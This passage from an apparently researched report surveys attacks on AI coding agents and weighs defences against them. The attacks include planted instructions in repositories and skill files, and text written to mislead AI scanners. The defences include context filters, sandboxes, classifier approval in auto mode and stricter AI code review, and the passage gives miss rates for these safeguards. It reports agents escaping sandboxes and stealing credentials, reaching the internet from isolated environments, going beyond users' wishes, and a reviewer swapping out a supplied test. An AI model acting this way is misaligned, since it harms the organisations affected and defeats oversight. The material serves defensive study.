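An investigator could find out what this extension did by reading its code, and could do the same for the program that Miasma installed once somebody had decoded it. In the jqwik and Codex cases, the text shows only what its author wanted the agent to do, so an investigator also needs a record of how the agent responded.

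### How common are these attacks?

There are no reliable public statistics on these attacks outside research. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra report that the number of skill files with risky or malicious instructions submitted to VirusTotal has risen steadily since the start of 2026. They don't give a count, and they caution that not all of these files were harmful. Submissions would also rise if more people used skills.

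Forever Security found that about half of its customers had someone running a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and that about a quarter of agent sessions opened a web browser. These figures measure exposure rather than actual attacks. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that they come from a company with a product to sell and that nobody has checked them independently. Companies that buy software to monitor agents probably also use agents more than most.

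SC Media reports that malicious Python packages have contained text meant to mislead AI scanners, and Cloudflare found such text in customers' scripts. This adds to the evidence that criminals write text for AI models.

Two Linux projects have created a harmless way to learn how often agents follow a project's instructions without supervision. Churchill (2026) explains in *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* that NetworkManager uses its instruction file to tell agents to include an unusual word in any message they write to the project. systemd uses its file to tell them to add a note that a person must delete before submitting the change. If the note is still there when the change arrives, probably nobody read the change first. Counting these marks would give only a minimum for how often this happens, because contributors who notice the marks can remove them.

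### An attack that looks like a mistake

None of these incidents relied only on edits that preserve the code's meaning, such as renaming a variable. The renaming attack on GitHub Copilot took place in the researchers' own simulated project, so it doesn't count as a case outside research.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would look like a colleague's oversight. Without a log of the assistant's context, an investigator could hardly trace the flaw to a renamed variable. Even then, the investigator would not know whether whoever renamed it meant harm.

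A lack of public reports is stronger evidence against conspicuous attacks than against subtle ones. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose attackers have succeeded 100 times, and each success had an independent 1% chance of being recognised and made public. The chance that the public has heard of none of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If each success instead had a 50% chance of becoming public, as might be true of attacks that delete files, the chance that the public had heard of none would fall to about 3% after only five successes.

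Companies can struggle to agree on the cause even when a failure is obvious and nobody suspects an attack. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over outages at Amazon. Internal documents first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. The Financial Times linked one outage to changes made by Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool, while Amazon called it a user error. A missing security check causes no outage, so it may never prompt an investigation.

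There is also reason to think such attacks are rare. Someone who can change a name in a shared project can often add a file that runs by itself, as the people behind Miasma did, and steal credentials without relying on a model.

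## Which review practices have been suggested, and how well do they work?

A team can act before the model reads anything, while the agent is working, or when somebody reviews the result. A measure that helps at one point may do nothing at another. For example, isolating the agent could have limited the damage in the 0DIN demonstration, but it would not have put back the protection that Claude left out of its greeting function.

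### Knowing and limiting what the model reads

*Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) advises companies to check third-party documentation as carefully as third-party code. A company can do this only if it knows which documents its assistants read, and the assistants that Štorek and colleagues examined kept no log of what they read. A useful log would record, for each passage, the file it came from, who last changed it and how it got into the context.

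A log of everything the model read would let an investigator run the same request again without a suspect passage and see whether the model then writes the check it had left out. The log would not prevent an attack, and the company would have to protect it because it would include any passwords the model had read. Nobody appears to have measured how often such logs help investigators find the cause of a flaw.

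A tool could also use provenance to separate text by author. Labels alone are a weak barrier because they are just more text in the same context. Auto mode in Claude Code goes further and withholds file contents from the classifier that approves actions. Anthropic first tried other arrangements. A classifier that also received the agent's messages and tool outputs did worse on real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its user's wishes. One that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and the cases involved an overeager agent rather than planted text.

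Because of this separation, if a command names a particular job on a server, the classifier can't distinguish a job the agent found in a search from one it made up. Friendly Fire probably exploited a similar gap.

If assistants let developers exclude files, reading fewer of them would leave an attacker fewer places to plant something. But it could also remove good examples. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol avoided a known flaw far more often when similar code in the project was secure, so an assistant that stops reading such code may write less secure code.

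### Filtering the context

Del Orbe and colleagues also built a two-layer filter. Before the model writes anything, the prompt layer scores the text for phrases that tend to excuse insecure code, such as a remark that the code is only a prototype. It also checks for advice that contradicts the security requirements and for statistically unusual text. After the model answers, the code layer runs static analysis, traces untrusted input through the program, and compares the answer with one from a clean prompt.

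Together, the two layers had a detection rate of 89.1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.3% on 560 cases not used for tuning, and they added about half a second to each request. The prompt layer alone detected 73.3% and the code layer alone 67.8%, so each caught some cases that the other missed.

The 0.3% false-alarm rate is less reassuring than it looks, because in a set of 560 cases, many of them attacks, it can amount to only one or two false alarms. The harmless prompts were also deliberately neutral and contained no security-related advice. Real projects contain many honest remarks about prototypes and old systems, and a filter that scores such phrases would probably flag some of them. Comparing against a clean prompt is also difficult in ordinary use, because the tool would have to identify which text to leave out.

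The detection rate comes from a narrow test. The newest of the four models was GPT-4 as of December 2024, so the result is dated. The programs were in Python and JavaScript, and the prompts had at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words), much shorter than those real assistants send. The attacks consisted of comments, hints and insecure examples. None relied only on a renamed variable, which would contain no phrase for a phrase filter to score.

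The test also did not include attackers who adapt to the filter, although Del Orbe and colleagues expect them to appear. *CodeSentinel* (2026) proposes another filter for text planted in code and tests it against attackers who know its design. A team considering a filter should ask its vendor for a test of that kind.

### Telling the assistant to write secure code

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) publishes a guide to the instruction files that assistants read. It recommends security instructions that are short, specific and easy to act on, covering the application's own code, the packages it depends on, and the language or platform. Balter and Wheeler (2025) explain in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* that models have learned from a lot of insecure code and that their results depend heavily on what people ask for. The Stack reports that the guide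 doesn't generally recommend telling a model to act as a security expert.

The preference for specific instructions fits the evidence. General security reminders made little difference in the NameTrap experiments or against the bug-report attacks that Peng and colleagues tested. Figma, a design software company, did better with rules about particular patterns, which its tools enforce while agents write code. It had roughly 50% fewer bugs that put unsafe data in logs, according to *Anthropic and Meta Agents be Hackin', Agentic Incident Response Notebooks*, an issue of the newsletter tl;dr sec. Peng and colleagues also found agents easiest to mislead about logging. But Figma's figure covers ordinary mistakes, and an attacker could still use a bug report to argue for an exception.

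The Codex incident showed that agents treat instruction files as trusted, so a team should review changes to these files as carefully as changes to the program, even though instructions take little effort to write.

### Sandboxes, credentials and the network

A sandbox limits what a harmful program can reach, and keeping access keys out of the sandbox leaves the program much less to steal. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but a lot of work to maintain. Someone has to configure each new ability the agent needs, and any task that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

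The AI Now Institute objects that sandboxes have flaws too. It cites two vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 in Claude Code's built-in sandbox, and warns that an attacker who can run code inside a sandbox can look for a way out. AI Now did not attempt an escape in Friendly Fire, so this objection relies on vulnerabilities that others found.

The newsletter tl;dr sec describes a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an AI agent escaped its sandbox and stole 136 credentials. One was a reusable key to the company's private network, which the agent used to add 181 machines to the network over four days. Avery Pennarun of Tailscale, which makes the network software, concluded that the key worked because it was long-lived and accessible to the agent, and recommends credentials that expire quickly. The newsletter also reports three incidents in which Claude models reached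 the internet from test environments that were supposed to be isolated, and compromised real organisations' systems.

None of these incidents began with a misleading repository, but they show why it matters to remove credentials as well as sandbox the agent. An agent that escapes a sandbox can do less without credentials. A flawed sandbox is still useful because the attacker has to find and exploit the flaw.

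Restricting network access could have interrupted the 0DIN attack when the script looked up its setting or when the command connected to the attacker, if the restriction covered both kinds of traffic. It would work less well against Miasma, which sent stolen keys to public GitHub repositories, because many developers need access to GitHub. Anthropic has since given auto mode a rule that checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination. The rule applies to the agent's own commands, so it wouldn't control a harmful program that was already running.

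### Set-up steps as untrusted code

Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a set-up command will run before running it. In tl;dr sec's summary, Nick Frichette of Datadog argues more broadly that developers should assume any project they mark as trusted can execute code. Reading the settings files beforehand helps, but a project can influence what runs in too many ways for a person to check them all.

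Approval requests also have to describe the action accurately. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that malicious repositories could trick six coding assistants while the user saw a harmless request, according to InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026).

Even an accurate request doesn't help if nobody reads it. AI Now points out that people tend to accept what an automated system proposes (automation bias) and become less attentive after many similar requests. It adds that developers without security training wouldn't recognise the signs of an attack like Friendly Fire even if they looked.

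Anthropic's data support AI Now on this point. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval. Many of those rejections must have been about design rather than safety, but the gap suggests that people think harder about a few large questions than about many small ones.

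### How often automatic approval goes wrong

Anthropic's remedy is to let a classifier decide. Its first tests, published in March, measured the classifier's quick check alone and then combined with the slower check that follows it. Tests published in August used new sets of dangerous actions.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone, March | 6.6% of real oversteps, 1.8% of artificial data thefts | 8.5% |
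| Both checks, March | 17% of real oversteps, 5.7% of artificial data thefts | 0.4% |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers, August | 11% | not reported |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before changes | 12% | not reported |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after changes | 7% | not reported |

The slower check removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. That may still be a sensible trade, because a user who finds the system blocking one in twelve harmless actions will be tempted to turn it off entirely.

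In the August tests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline is good evidence of approval fatigue. The comparison probably makes the classifier look better than it is, because the testers worked in a prepared environment and had no project of their own to lose. The commands were also obviously dangerous to anyone who read them. In Friendly Fire, the command looked like the security test the user had asked for, and a rate measured on obvious dangers is weak evidence about disguised ones.

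Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic had never received these attacks, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples it had worked on.

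Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all these tests. It still tells users to review Claude's actions themselves when a high-stakes change affects live systems.

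### AI Now's stricter rule

AI Now and Anthropic agree that people approve agents' actions too readily, but they draw opposite conclusions. Anthropic has a model make most of the approval decisions. AI Now would bar giving untrusted data to agents that can execute code or reach critical systems. This rule also covers agents that execute nothing, if an automated process uses their output without cleaning it or if people base security decisions on it. AI Now doesn't accept manual approval as a substitute for the rule where developers work under time pressure.

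No experiment has tested the rule, but it would have stopped the 0DIN attack and Friendly Fire, because both needed the agent to execute something.

Following AI Now's advice would make coding agents much less useful, because nearly all software depends on libraries written by strangers, and an agent that can't run the tests can't check its own work. AI Now addresses the advice to organisations with safety-critical operations, which have the most to lose and may accept this drawback. Most other companies won't, but they could let one agent read unfamiliar code and report on it, and let another run code only in an isolated environment. However, the report could pass on the attacker's suggestion, which is presumably why AI Now's rule extends to output.

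The ban on execution also offers little protection against vulnerable code, which an agent can write without running anything.

### Reviewing generated code as if a stranger wrote it

Del Orbe and colleagues recommend that companies treat an assistant's output as untrusted and require a security review of generated code in high-risk functions. The reviewer would read the code as if an unknown contributor had sent it, even though the project's history lists a colleague as the author.

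A reviewer looking for a missing check does better to ask what the function must reject, such as a redirect to an unknown website, and then look for the line that rejects it. Suspicion alone won't reveal what is missing from functions like those that Štorek and colleagues print. An AI reviewer may also need to be asked. The models that Sun and colleagues tested usually found the flaw in their own code when asked, but seldom mentioned it otherwise.

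The team can turn the answer into a test. For the redirect function, the test would supply an address outside the permitted domain and check that the function refuses it. Štorek and colleagues used security tests to identify the vulnerabilities in their study, so such tests catch these flaws once somebody has written them. But if the assistant writes the tests from the same context as the code, it may overlook the same thing in both.

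### What stricter AI review adds

In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that persistent contributors sometimes got vulnerable code approved. The researchers then tested other review methods on the 33 cases where an ordinary review by Claude Sonnet 5 had failed. All of these methods used Sonnet 5 except one, which used a stronger model.

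| Review method | Attacks caught, of 33 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 0 | $12 |
| Ordinary review by Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
| Static analysis, with confirmed findings blocking approval | 20 | $50 |
| Whole change re-examined each time | 22 | $53 |
| Check on the root cause | 23 | $52 |
| Supplied test for the vulnerability | 29 | $73 |

In the root-cause check, the reviewer judges whether a revision prevents the underlying security violation, not just whether it fixes the reviewer's earlier complaint. Sonnet 5 caught more attacks with this check than the stronger Fable 5.1 did with the ordinary instructions, and it cost less. The difference was five cases in 33, which could be luck.

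Luck may explain part of every gain in the table. The ordinary review caught none of the 33 because Gong and colleagues selected cases it had gotten wrong. They didn't run it again, and since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, a second ordinary review might also have caught some.

The supplied test is an idealized condition, because a reviewer seldom has a working test for a flaw that nobody has reported. Even with the test, the reviewer approved four vulnerable changes. In one of those cases, it replaced the supplied test with one for a different flaw.

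None of the six methods rejected any of the developers' genuine fixes for the same vulnerabilities, but each method judged only 33 fixes. A reviewer that wrongly rejects 5% of good changes would still have about an 18% chance of approving all 33. Even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms at a company that reviews a lot of code.

Gong and colleagues advise teams to use ordinary review as a cheap first pass and switch to a stricter method when a security risk appears. They suggest the root-cause check to catch the most attacks and static analysis to minimize cost. The total costs of these two methods differed by only $2 across all 33 cases, so cost is a poor reason to choose between them.

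They also advise reviewers to give full feedback at first, but to withhold the location and explanation once a security-sensitive problem appears. This would make it harder for honest contributors to fix rejected patches. Gong and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents resolved 21% of rejected patches after receiving an explanation and 8% after receiving only the verdict. A project could reduce this harm by explaining the problem in full to contributors it already knows.

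People who submit an agent's work should compare the agent's description with the final change and correct any security claim that the code doesn't support.

### Reviewers that make different mistakes

Together, the five stricter methods caught all 33 attacks, but only seven attacks were caught by all five. Without the supplied test, the other four methods would together have caught 30. Using all four would have cost about $250, about 20 times as much as ordinary review.

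Adding a reviewer helps less the more its mistakes overlap with those of the other reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 4% of flaws (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same flaws, they still both miss 20%, and the team also has to deal with the second reviewer's false alarms.

Figma runs Claude Code and Codex in parallel because they catch different bugs, according to tl;dr sec. Figma tested the pair on 66 real vulnerabilities that human reviewers and static analysis had missed. Outside researchers had reported 46 of these through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, and the other 20 came from incidents and audits. Together the two agents caught 50 of the 66 (75.8%). Neither tl;dr sec nor InfoQ gives a separate rate for each agent, so it is hard to judge from their accounts how much the second one adds. The vulnerabilities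 were also ordinary flaws, not attempts to deceive a reviewer.

Figma reduced false alarms before trying to catch more flaws. Its engineers labelled the false alarms from eight weeks of pull requests by hand, and raised the share of alarms that were real from 15% to 80%. They then added a pass in which a model judged the findings, which increased the share of known flaws detected by about 30%. They advised InfoQ's readers to work in this order because testing a reviewer on old bugs can show what it misses but reveals little about its false alarms.

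Cloudflare divides reviews by subject, with up to seven specialised reviewers checking each change for security, performance, documentation and other matters. A coordinating agent then removes duplicate findings and judges how serious the rest are. The company has used this system on tens of thousands of changes. In its security audits, Cloudflare also assigns agents to try to disprove each finding, which should reduce false alarms but doesn't help with flaws that nobody reported.

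Specialist reviewers that run on the same model may still share its blind spots. Models from different companies can share them too, since the Friendly Fire attack worked on both Claude and GPT-5.5 without changes. A security test or static analyser works differently from a language model, so adding one may make the review more independent than adding a third model would.

### Guidance from public bodies

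Del Orbe and colleagues note that OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. US agencies issued two sets of voluntary guidance in October 2026 that are relevant to agents more generally.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) led work on advice for strengthening the sandboxes in which companies test their most advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). With NIST, they also list ten practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

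The sandbox advice is for model developers, though a software team could use some of it. The incident practices would be most useful to a company whose agent had already run something harmful. The OpenSSF guide is more relevant to everyday work with a coding assistant, but it covers what to tell the assistant rather than how to review its output.

### The practices compared

| Practice | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
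|---|---|---|
| Log the provenance of the context | Nobody can trace a flaw to what the assistant read | Reasoning only |
| Withhold file contents from the model that approves actions | Planted text influences the approval | Limited: Anthropic's own comparisons, without figures |
| Filter the context | Comments or documentation recommend insecure code | Weak: old models, short prompts and no adaptive attackers |
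| Give specific security instructions | The assistant omits a usual protection | Limited: one company's results for logging bugs |
| Use a sandbox with no credentials and a restricted network | The agent runs harmful code | Good reasons to expect less damage, but sandboxes have failed |
| Ask a person to approve each command | The agent takes a dangerous action | Poor: testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands |
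| Let a classifier approve commands | The same, with fewer interruptions | Moderate for obvious dangers, weak for disguised ones |
| Bar agents that can execute code from reading untrusted data | A repository leads the agent to run something harmful | Strong logic, no trials and a high cost |
| Test security properties | Working code lacks a check | Strong for the properties that somebody tests |
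| Check the root cause during review | A revision fixes the complaint but not the vulnerability | Promising: 23 of 33 selected cases |
| Combine reviewers that err differently | One reviewer overlooks a flaw | Promising: small tests, and models share some weaknesses |
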